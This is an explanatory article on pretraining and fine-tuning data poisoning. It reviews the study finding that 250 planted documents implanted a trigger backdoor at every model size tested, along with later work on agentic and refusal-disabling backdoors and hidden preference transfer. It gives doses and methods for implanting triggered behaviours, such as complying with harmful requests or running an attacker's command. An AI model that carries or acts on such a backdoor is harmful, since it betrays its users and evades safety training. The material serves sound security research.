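# How Few Documents Can Change What a Language Model Learns

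## How documents enter training, and how to measure a dose

A large language model generates text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, most of it collected from the public web, where anyone can publish something that a future model learns from. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists personal websites and blog posts among its training text. A planted document is a text that somebody wrote or placed to change what a model learns, whatever the motive. Researchers who study attacks call it a poisoned document. The number of planted documents needed depends on what their author wants to change, and it can look tiny or impractically large depending on the unit used.

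### From a web page to a trained model

Before training, software splits all the text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which together determine the probability it assigns to every possible next token. Training changes those numbers. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections to improve its performance (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

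One such adjustment is a gradient step. The training software takes a batch of text and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. From these probabilities it computes the loss, the average of −log p over the batch, which is close to zero when the right tokens had high probabilities and grows as those probabilities fall. It then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. That list of slopes is the gradient. Finally it moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

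new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the move. Real training uses refinements of this rule, but all that remains of a document after a step is still a slight shift in the weights, which later steps can reinforce or undo.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a model with 7 billion parameters trained in batches of about 4 million tokens. Training on the full corpus takes more than a million steps, with one batch per step. A document of 1,680 tokens would make up about 0.04% of one batch, alongside a couple of thousand other documents.

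Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, teaches the model to predict text in general. It produces a base model, which can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant or agent by fine-tuning it on example conversations, training it on pairs of better and worse answers, and using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training datasets are much smaller and developers check them more closely, so a stranger's web page is most likely to enter during pretraining.

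Most crawled web pages are removed before training. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the web. Simple rules against spam, repetition, unsuitable length and languages other than English left 38.8 billion. The team then removed duplicates, selected further for quality and added material from other sources. The final mix held 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages. The chance that a text put on the web ends up in such a final corpus is its inclusion probability. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) treat it as the product of three chances: that the text can get onto a page at all, that the crawler's text extraction keeps it, and that it passes the filters. The number of documents published therefore differs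 from the number trained on. At an inclusion probability of 1%, getting a hundred documents into the corpus would take ten thousand on the web.

The corpus also grows with the model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported on more than 400 models of different sizes and concluded that the best use of a given computing budget is to double the training tokens whenever model size doubles. Researchers took from it a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, and they call a model trained at that ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after the model in the study. At that ratio, a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion. Developers now often use far more tokens per parameter, and the smaller Olmo 3 model had roughly 850. At either ratio, a fixed number of documents becomes a smaller share of the corpus as models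 grow.

### Trained weights and fetched pages

A chatbot can also repeat something from a page that never entered its training data, because many chatbots search the web while they answer. The software fetches a page and adds its text to the model's input along with the user's question, and the model uses both to write its reply. This process, called retrieval, does not change the model's trained weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds web access and other components to models.

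A single fetched page can be enough to influence a model's answer, but it affects only the conversation in which the software fetches it. If the owner deletes the page, it stops influencing future searches once stored copies are gone. What a model learns in training is stored in its weights and affects every user of that model, even without an internet connection, and deleting the original page doesn't remove it.

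A chatbot with web access can also use a page soon after it goes online, whereas training data have a cutoff. The Common Crawl data for Olmo 3 stop at the end of 2024, so they cannot include a page first published in 2025. If someone posts an article on Monday and a chatbot quotes it on Tuesday, the chatbot almost certainly retrieved it. To find out whether an article changed the weights, one has to compare models trained with and without the article, with web access switched off.

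### Four kinds of target

Documents might change at least four things about a model, and research on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

Attack researchers have studied backdoors, or triggered behaviours, more than any other kind. A model with a backdoor acts normally until a particular cue, the trigger, appears in its input, and then does something else, such as producing gibberish or switching language. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because a tester who does not know the trigger has no reason to type it.

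A factual belief can affect a model's answers without a trigger. If training has shifted a model towards the false claim that one river is longer than another, anyone who asks about the rivers may get the wrong answer. In the simplest tests, "belief" means only that the model assigns a higher probability to one statement than to its rival. These tests don't measure whether the model would use the claim in reasoning or maintain it when challenged.

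A preference, such as a tendency to recommend one maker's printers over another's, also reaches every user who asks for a comparison. Unlike a factual belief, a preference may have no correct answer to check it against, so a biased recommendation is harder to spot than a false measurement.

General conduct is broader still. It covers how an assistant behaves across many tasks and topics, including whether it deceives its users or accepts correction.

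Rare triggers, factual claims and conduct plausibly require different doses. A rare trigger appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, so almost no other document teaches the model anything different about it. A claim about a well-known river or company competes with everything else on the web about that subject. Developers deliberately reshape conduct in post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted four kinds of content at the same dose. The effects of three measurably survived post-training, but those of the fourth, a backdoor meant to switch off safety training, did not.

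### Count, share and exposure

Two measures of a dose dominate the literature. The count is the absolute number of planted documents. The share is their percentage of all training text, normally measured in tokens. Converting one into the other takes the average length of a document and the size of the corpus:

share = (documents × tokens per document) ÷ total training tokens

The planted documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The table converts in both directions for four corpora. The largest is the training corpus of Meta's Llama 3, at 15 trillion tokens, a figure that *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) gives for comparison with its own models.

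| Corpus | Total tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.001% | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla-optimal, 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 70 | about 7,100 |
| Chinchilla-optimal, 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 1,500 | about 155,000 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 0.000007% | about 35,000 | about 3.5 million |
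| Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 0.000003% | about 89,000 | about 9 million |

Depending on the size of the corpus, a share of 0.001% may be an afternoon's writing or a small library. A percentage is therefore little help in judging the effort involved unless the corpus size is given with it.

A share of the training data is ambiguous unless it is specified as a share of documents or of tokens. Academic papers make up about 2% of the documents in the Olmo 3 mix but 13.6% of its tokens, because papers are long. A count of documents is also ambiguous, because a planted document can be as short as a paragraph or as long as a book.

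Repetition complicates the count further, since a model may train on one document several times. Popular web datasets overlap because their makers start from the same Common Crawl archives. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) removed duplicates across its sources and lost 11.6% of its tokens, most of them copies shared between such datasets. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a corpus of about 450 billion tokens that combines two of the same datasets without removing the overlap, so one published page can enter twice. Some repetition is deliberate. Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates and then repeated material they rated highly. Their selection of mathematical web pages grew from 34 billion tokens in the pool to 152 billion in the mix, or between four and five exposures for an average page. Removing duplicates may also reduce a thousand identical copies on a thousand sites to one. The effect on the weights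 depends on the number of exposures in training, which an outside writer can seldom know.

No single measure of dose predicts every outcome. Wei and colleagues studied memorisation, meaning whether a model can reproduce or recognise particular passages, biographies and test questions. They inserted the same texts, some once and some up to 256 times, into a corpus of 100 billion tokens and another of 500 billion. At the same number of repetitions, models trained on the larger corpus memorised less on nearly every test. The number of copies alone is therefore a misleading measure of dose for memorisation.

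Damage to a model's overall quality also depends on the share of training data that is corrupted, at least in the experiments of Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary clean text. The results fit a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a. If the loss varied smoothly around a clean optimum, a would normally be 2, because the slope is zero at an optimum and the leading effect is therefore quadratic. Ten times the share would then do a hundred times the damage. The trained models gave fractional exponents instead, and these changed with model size and length of training. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than attack studies do because they were studying general degradation rather than one hidden behaviour.

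In fine-tuning, neither the number of planted examples nor their share of the data is always enough to measure the dose. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) used planted examples to teach a model to answer one named person in German. With 1,500 planted examples, the habit reached a peak rate between 42% and 62% in every run, even with 400,000 clean examples. With 500, adding clean data weakened the habit once the average batch held less than one planted example, so the effect of the same dilution depended on the number of planted examples.

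### The old assumption of a fixed share

Before late 2025, researchers on pretraining attacks usually stated the dose as a share of the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, wrote of 0.01% or 0.001% of a dataset, and Zhang and colleagues took 0.1% as their main dose, which is a billion tokens in every trillion. If an attack needs a fixed share, it takes about 7,000 documents for a small model and 9 million for one trained on as much text as Llama 3, as the last column of the table shows. Large models would then be protected by the size of their training sets. Anthropic later called the assumption unrealistic because it led to experiments with volumes of planted text that would probably never exist.

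Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could reach 0.1% of the training data, and their estimate shows why it matters whether a dose is measured as a share or as a count. They assumed that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens and that Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the training data, which gives 0.27% of the whole. In the Olmo 3 mix, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply only 0.04%, so the same calculation gives about 0.003%, far below the supposed requirement of 0.1%. But that is still about 160 million tokens, or nearly 100,000 documents of the length in the table.

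Their experiments could not settle which reading was right, because they trained every model, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. When the corpus size is fixed, count and share change in proportion. Fixing the share creates a related problem, because the count then grows with the corpus. In 2026, Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference, still set the dose as a percentage of tokens and let the corpus grow with the model, so their largest model trained on 20 times as much planted text as their smallest. Souly and colleagues separated the two measures by holding the count fixed while the corpus grew, and found that 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor at every model size they tried.

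## The finding that 250 documents suffice at every size tested

Souly and colleagues published their experiments in October 2025. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and two universities. Their evidence that larger models need no more planted documents than smaller ones is good within the range they tested, but that range is much narrower than many retellings suggest.

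### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

The main experiment put equal numbers of planted documents into corpora of very different sizes. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on the Chinchilla-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the text. At any given stage of training, such as halfway, models with the same total number of planted documents had processed about the same number of them, but the largest model had processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

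In that comparison, larger models also train on more text. The extra clean text might weaken the planted documents while a larger model learns more from each one, and the two effects might cancel out. To vary the dilution without changing the model's size, the team also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. This gave eight pairings of model and corpus, with corpora ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team tested three doses of planted documents for each pairing, with three runs per dose that differed only in their random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

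The implanted behaviour was crude. The model was to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless. Anthropic explained that the team chose it because success is easy to measure, even in a base model at any stage of pretraining. Many behaviours that are more worrying can't be measured in a base model. For example, a base model has never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger. To test for a backdoor that disables refusals, the team would have had to post-train every model first.

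### How the team measured gibberish

The measure was perplexity, which comes from the same quantity as the training loss:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token, and exp undoes the logarithm. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among. It is 1 if the model always gives the next token a probability of 1, and 50 if the model spreads its probability evenly over 50 candidates at every step. The team took 300 passages from outside the training data and had the model continue each one with and without the trigger. The score was the average perplexity of the continuations with the trigger minus the average for those without it.

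Ordinary continuations had a perplexity below about 30 in the three larger models and between about 25 and 50 in the smallest. The team counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because they judged, qualitatively, that text is noticeably degraded by then. The exact threshold matters little, since every successful run ended far above it. But the score is an average, so a moderate rise could mean mildly disordered text after every prompt or complete gibberish after only some of them.

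### What 100, 250 and 500 documents did

Models of every size reliably learned the backdoor from 250 planted documents, but none did from 100. With 250 documents, the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The table gives approximate values from the charts that Anthropic published for the 250-document runs on Chinchilla-optimal corpora.

| Model (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Stage of training at which triggered output began to degrade | Rise in perplexity late in training |
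|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 400–500 |

The smallest model had the weakest backdoor and learned it last, even though planted documents made up a share of its training text about 22 times as large as in the largest model's. If that share decided the outcome, the smallest model's backdoor should have been the strongest. Anthropic described success as nearly identical across sizes. That fits the 500-document runs, in which all four models began to degrade about a quarter of the way through training and finished between 355 and 460. It slightly overstates the similarity in the 250-document runs.

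The team tried only three doses, so the exact minimum is also unknown. It lies somewhere between 100 documents, which failed, and 250, which worked. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, triggered output began to degrade after about 100 to 125 planted documents, so the dose of 100 may have fallen just short. The smallest model needed between 150 and 250, so 250 was little more than it required.

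The runs on half and double the usual amount of text are the most direct evidence against the old assumption that planted documents must make up a fixed share of the corpus. In both of the smaller models, the jump came after about the same number of planted documents at all three corpus sizes (half, usual and double). This comparison covers a fourfold range in the amount of text. The wider claim, which covers a range of more than 40-fold, relies on comparing models of different sizes.

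### A language switch in a half-trained model

Gibberish is a general breakdown of the model's output, and a more specific behaviour might not follow the same pattern. Souly and colleagues therefore ran a second set of experiments in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. The snapshots let the team resume training at a chosen point instead of starting from scratch.

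They measured three things: how often the model switched language after the trigger (the attack success rate), how often it stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it stayed in English after a string that only resembled the trigger. The last measure shows how precise a backdoor is. A backdoor that similar strings can also set off is more likely to be discovered by accident.

To test whether the proportion of planted samples mattered, the team resumed training from the halfway snapshot for 300 steps, varying that proportion from 0.1% to 5% of the data. Runs with a lower proportion processed far more clean text before reaching the same number of planted samples. When the team plotted success against the number of planted samples processed so far, the curves for the different proportions overlapped.

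The timing of the planted samples made little difference either. The team took snapshots of Pythia about a quarter of the way through its training, halfway, and very near the end, then trained each on ten batches containing only planted samples. With the learning rate held equal, all three had high success rates after four batches, regardless of how much clean text they had already been trained on. With the learning rates that Pythia's developers had originally used, about the same number of batches sufficed, but the earliest snapshot's results were more erratic.

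Four batches of 1,024 samples come to about 4,100 planted samples, many more than 250, but packing planted samples together made each one less effective, so the two figures are not directly comparable. When the team varied the proportion of planted samples within a batch from 10% to 50%, denser batches required more planted samples in total for the same success. At a given density, it hardly mattered whether a planted batch came at every step, every second step or every fifth. The team suspected that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour, so samples crowded into one update are partly wasted. An outsider's documents would normally be spread thinly through a huge corpus, so such crowding should be rare.

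A Pythia model with the backdoor scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks, so these scores did not reveal the backdoor.

### Slow decay under clean training

The team then continued training several of these models on clean text alone, for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean training as the one before. Precision recovered much faster, as the model soon stopped reacting to strings that only resembled the trigger. For a while, clean training therefore made the backdoor harder to find but left most of it in place.

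How long a backdoor lasted depended on how the model had learned it. The team compared backdoors learned from three mixtures of planted and clean data. All three had reached nearly 100% success, but they decayed at different speeds. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the team declined to propose a rule.

These tests lasted 1,700 steps, little more than 1% of the 143,000 in Pythia's full training. Most of a pretraining run may come after a document seen early on, so a backdoor could still fade later. The main experiment partly addresses this concern, since its planted documents were scattered through the whole corpus and the backdoor was still strong at the end. But that model kept training on new planted documents, so the result doesn't show how long the backdoor would last without them.

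### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so here the team could vary the amount of clean data more widely and try a more harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Each planted example, in which the model complied with a harmful request containing the trigger, had a counterpart in which it refused a harmful request without the trigger. The rest of the training data consisted of harmless instructions and answers.

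Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many planted examples the backdoor needed. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public service, though that model needed more planted examples than Llama did. The team could not say why it needed more, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

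In a language-switching version of the GPT-3.5 experiment, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Those planted examples made up 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

The "near" in the paper's "near-constant" has a mathematical form. The team used software to search for a simple formula linking the success rate to the number of planted examples, β, and the size of the dataset, n. For Llama it found:

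success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

As β grows, 0.86^β approaches zero, so n is raised to a power ever closer to zero and the size of the dataset stops mattering. For a fixed success rate, the required β grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is extremely slow. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only three or four planted examples, for any target success rate below the formula's ceiling of 86%. The equivalent formula for the Pythia experiments had no term for dataset size. The team warned against relying on these equations, since many different formulas fit the same points and small changes to the data would yield others. The equations summarise the range tested and are a poor basis for predictions about corpora millions of times larger than a fine-tuning set.

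### When order and learning rate mattered

All of those fine-tuning results come from randomly ordered data. When the team grouped the planted examples together, the amount of clean data did matter.

Planted examples placed at the start of Llama's fine-tuning mostly failed because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, the success rate was close to zero, however many planted examples had come first. Planted examples placed at the end worked well if there were at least 100. With only 20, the start worked better, which surprised the team. Their best guess was that the clean fine-tuning had changed the model's weights in a way that made the behaviour harder to learn. Consistent with this, fewer planted examples were needed at the end after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000. The team still had no good explanation and recommended further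 study.

The learning rate had a larger effect than dataset size did in any randomly ordered run. For GPT-3.5, cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of planted examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Llama also needed more examples at lower rates. Developers often reduce the learning rate as training proceeds. When the team did this with Llama, planted examples at the end of fine-tuning largely stopped working because each step was by then too small to teach much.

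The number of documents needed, such as 250, therefore depends on how the model is trained. It was steady across corpus sizes in runs where the planted documents were spread evenly. It might be different if a developer changed the learning rate or kept the most trusted text for the end of training.

### From 13 billion parameters to "any size"

Much of the coverage left such conditions out. Berkowitz (2025), in *How a Handful of Malicious Documents Can Backdoor Massive AI Models*, described poisoning as a practical risk for all AI models "regardless of their size". The Anthropic post he was summarising was titled "A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size". Nolan (2025), in the *Fortune* article *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*, wrote incorrectly that the study had found the same effect in small models and in the largest on the market. The largest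 model the team poisoned in pretraining had 13 billion parameters, and the team had built it for the purpose. Nolan did report that the gibberish test was harmless and unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models.

Researchers have overstated the result too. An Oxford summary of the work by Souly and colleagues used the phrase "regardless of model size or training data volume". *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) cited the study as proof that a small number of samples compromises "frontier models". The closest the study came to testing a frontier model was fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was already old by then.

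The original announcements qualified the finding more in their text than in their titles. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* limited the claim to "every model we tested". Anthropic wrote that it was "still unclear if this pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors", and that earlier work had found some of those behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails, harder to implant than gibberish. The paper is less consistent, because it calls for more research on how much data complex behaviours require but states in its conclusion, without qualification, that attacks become easier as models scale up.

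Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times the largest corpus in the study. Corpora within the study varied by a factor of about 43, so applying the result to Llama 3 means extrapolating over a wider range than the one in which the trend was observed. The trend might well continue, because nothing in the data suggests that the required number of documents was starting to rise, but no experiment has tested it at that scale.

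A less obvious gap is the ratio of training text to model size. The team never trained a model on more than 40 tokens per parameter, whereas the smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on about 850. If larger models withstand dilution partly because they learn more from each document, a small model trained on an enormous corpus would face the same dilution without that advantage. The half-and-double runs are reassuring, but they cover only a small part of this range.

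The behaviours tested in pretraining were also simple. Producing gibberish and switching to German both need little more than a strong link between a trigger and a change in the output. In an interview with Nolan, Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author of the paper, described the dangers of a model that drops its safety training on cue and one that becomes less helpful to certain groups of people. The team tested neither in pretraining. They implanted something like the first in fine-tuning, where an outsider would need access to the developer's own data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also accepts that the study makes attacks through the data supply more plausible, but says it does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

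None of the 72 models went through realistic post-training. The team tried a small imitation of it on the language-switching models, using German questions answered in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared from Pythia. They did not claim that the 250-document backdoor would survive in a finished assistant.

Finally, the planted documents went straight into the training data without passing through a crawler or filter. Anthropic argued that getting documents into the training data was always the attacker's main difficulty, and that the exact number matters less. It pointed out that an attacker who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer. The study did not test that substitution, and the result on dense batches is a reason to doubt that one very long document would be as effective as many scattered ones.

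### What later experiments found

The Alan Turing Institute, one of the institutions behind the original study, has directly replicated it. Its *Replication Guide* describes a 190-million-parameter model of the Olmo 3 design, trained on 3.8 billion tokens with 250 planted documents among them. The trigger raised perplexity by 916, compared with 9 in an otherwise identical clean model. The effect shrank under instruction tuning but stayed above the threshold of 50. This confirms the basic result in a different model family with different training text. However, the model was smaller than any in the original study, and the planted documents made up a larger share of its training data. Whether 250 documents suffice for much larger models remains an open question.

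In the same exercise, a clean model received the 250 documents all at once, after pretraining. Its triggered perplexity rose far higher, but even without the trigger it scored 12,668, compared with about 50 for the clean model without those documents. It did not strictly have a backdoor, because it produced gibberish all the time. Clean text mixed with the planted documents apparently helps a model learn when the behaviour should stay off.

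At least two other groups have found that the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an attack that made models reveal their fine-tuning data. With 100 planted examples, it worked about equally well in datasets of 2,500 and 10,000. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, with varying numbers of planted and clean examples. The target was a hidden misuse of software tools, and a run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. Success again depended more on the number of planted examples than on their share. But no run succeeded with fewer than 750, and 750 could fail even when they made up nearly half the data. Success became common only from about 1,000, more than ten times what GPT-3.5 had needed to learn its language switch.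 The number needed can therefore differ widely between behaviours, even if it is nearly constant for any one of them.

The hardest test so far concerns agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained from scratch. The team, which included two researchers from the 2025 study, planted documents only in the pretraining text, gave each model a full course of clean post-training, and then checked whether a trigger made the finished agent run an attacker's command. They counted a test prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

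At all three sizes, 250 documents produced no successes. With 2,500, the best result was success on 1.4% of prompts. The planted documents in this study were about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held only about an eighth as much text as the 250 in the earlier study. But 2,500 of them held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had been enough to produce gibberish, so the shorter documents do not fully explain the failure.

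Hu and colleagues' results at 50,000 documents are hard to reconcile with the idea that the number of documents needed stays constant across model sizes. They used the same kind of trigger for each model and trained each on a corpus proportional to its size. The final success rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. But these were single runs, and chance strongly affects experiments of this kind. In the team's main experiment, three runs that differed only in their random seeds ended with success rates between 24% and 84%. At the main dose of 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model reached 93% with one type of trigger and only 10.5% with another.

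It is also unclear whether the smaller doses failed because the models never learned the behaviour or because they learned it and then lost it in post-training. Measurements straight after pretraining cannot settle this, because a base model doesn't yet know the conversation format used in the test. Even the backdoors that later worked well usually scored low at that stage. The experiment does establish that 250 documents of this kind were not enough to produce a working backdoor in a finished agent, at model sizes where 250 longer documents had been enough to make a base model produce gibberish.

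The effect of model size also varies by behaviour. *ToxScreen* (2026) describes attempts to implant several backdoors in models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that switched off refusals worked 72% to 82% of the time in models of 8 and 12 billion parameters but only weakly in models of 4 billion or fewer. Another, which changed the sentiment of the model's answers, worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. Models from different developers differ in more than size, so these results do not isolate the effect of size. They do give reason not to assume that an attack that works at two sizes will work at a third.

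The kind of clean data can matter as well as the amount, which is mostly what Souly and colleagues varied. In *Homeopathic Learning*, models learned to answer one person in German when the clean examples were number sequences, but never when general instructions and answers replaced all of those sequences. The setting is artificial, but the result suggests that equal amounts of clean text can offer very different protection.

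One experiment contradicts the finding. Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on short answers written by another model that had been told to love Catholicism, after removing every visible reference to the subject. The fine-tuned model then tended to name Catholicism when asked for its favourites. A dataset of 2,000 planted and 3,000 clean examples had as strong an effect as one of 4,000 planted and 6,000 clean, so doubling the number of planted examples made no difference while their share stayed at 40%. But that share is far higher than any outsider could reach in a pretraining corpus, and the experiment used only one model and one target. The preference also had no trigger, so the clean examples trained the model on the same kinds of ordinary questions that the planted ones were meant to influence.

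## Why the number of documents can matter more than their share

The share of planted data hardly mattered in the 250-document gibberish experiment, but it decided the outcome in the experiment by Draganov and colleagues. These results may be compatible, because the clean examples in the Draganov experiment competed directly with the planted ones, while almost no clean text in the gibberish experiment contained the trigger.

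Competition from other text may explain why the number of documents needed stays nearly constant. A model might also need a minimum number of separate updates to learn a behaviour, however much clean text comes between them, or larger models might learn more from each document and so make up for the extra dilution. Researchers have measured the effect of model size directly. Souly and colleagues left the idea about updates as a hypothesis for further study, and they did not test the competition explanation by varying the number of pretraining documents that contained the trigger in a harmless context.

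### Competition from other documents

A toy model shows why competition could matter so much. It is only an illustration, not a fit to any experiment. Suppose that n planted documents continue a certain context in one way, that m contrary documents continue it in another, and that n is already large enough for the model to have learned from the planted ones at all. If p is the probability that the model gives to the planted continuation, its loss on these documents is

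loss = −n log p − m log(1 − p)

and training pushes p towards the value where this loss is lowest:

p = n ÷ (n + m)

| Contrary documents (m) | Learned probability with 250 planted documents | The same, after the corpus and m grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 250 | 50% | 9% |
| 24,750 | 1% | 0.1% |

In the toy model, when no documents contradict the planted ones, the size of the corpus doesn't matter, and the number of planted documents matters only because it determines whether the model passes the learning threshold. When many documents contradict them, the number of contradicting documents grows with the corpus, so the number of planted documents must grow in proportion to have the same effect. Their share then matters, but it is their share of the documents on that topic. A few hundred pages could be most of what the web has on a small village and still be a negligible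 part of the corpus.

Draganov and colleagues' result fits this prediction, since the effect stayed the same as long as the share did. Researchers have also tried to implant preferences between well-known brands, which are another contested case.

Real models won't follow the formula exactly, because it gives every document equal weight, ignores the order in which the model sees them, and assumes a clear boundary around "the same context", which exists for a trigger but not for a topic. If a chatbot always picks the most likely continuation, its output will also change suddenly as p gradually rises, with no visible effect at 49% and a complete one at 51%.

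The closest thing to a test of contrary examples comes from fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues took two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo that had learned to switch to German from 90 and 180 planted examples, in datasets of 10,000, and further trained both on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these corrective examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, whereas tens of thousands of neutral examples had barely affected how well the model learned the backdoor. This suggests that examples that specifically discourage a behaviour counteract it far more than clean text in general does. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the corrective examples came after the planted ones, while the neutral ones were mixed in with them.

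### A minimum number of updates

One gradient step moves the weights only slightly, so a model will seldom learn a new behaviour from a single document. When planted documents are thinly spread, nearly every one falls in a separate batch and contributes to a separate step, so 250 documents produce about 250 useful steps whether the corpus has 12 billion or 260 billion tokens. This would also explain why Souly and colleagues needed more planted samples when they packed the samples densely into batches.

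Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, set out a simple model of this kind for facts. Each exposure to a fact adds a little progress, and the model can recall the fact once the total passes a threshold τ. Their assumptions imply that

exposures needed ≈ τ ÷ (η × Σ gᵢ² ÷ √vᵢ)

where η is the learning rate, gᵢ is the slope of the loss on that fact with respect to weight i, and vᵢ is the average squared slope of that weight over ordinary batches. The sum runs over all the weights. The square root is there because Adam, a widely used optimisation method, scales each weight's updates down when its gradients are usually large.

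This formula does not include the size of the corpus, so it implies that a fixed number of exposures would be enough however large the corpus is. But Lu and Zhang deliberately left out forgetting and any interaction between facts, which are the main ways other text could interfere. The formula also implies that cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth would require 16 times as many exposures. When Souly and colleagues made that cut with GPT-3.5, the number of planted examples needed rose only from 20 to 90. The formula therefore gets the direction right but greatly overstates the effect, at least for fine-tuning.

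Lu and Zhang's experiments show something like a threshold. They trained small models, with about 40 million parameters, on a billion tokens of web text mixed with biographies of 20,000 invented people. Each biography appeared between 1 and 256 times. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures. When trained with 4-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, the same network needed about 1.5 times as many exposures, although its loss on ordinary text was only 2% higher. Part of that gap came from testing the model in 4-bit arithmetic too, and the ratio fell to 1.3 when both versions were tested at the higher precision.

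*SilentCall* also found a threshold in its fine-tuning runs, and adding planted examples beyond it did not make the backdoor stronger. Near the threshold, success depended on the random seed, and the training loss did not indicate which runs would succeed. The toy model assumes this kind of threshold, with the number of planted examples determining whether the model learns the behaviour at all and competition determining how often it then appears.

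### What larger models learn from each example

The idea that larger models are easier to poison predates the 250-document result. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which either none or 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were planted. One set of planted examples showed compliance with harmful requests, another criticised a politician, and a third was meant to teach the model to write insecure code only when the prompt mentioned a certain year.

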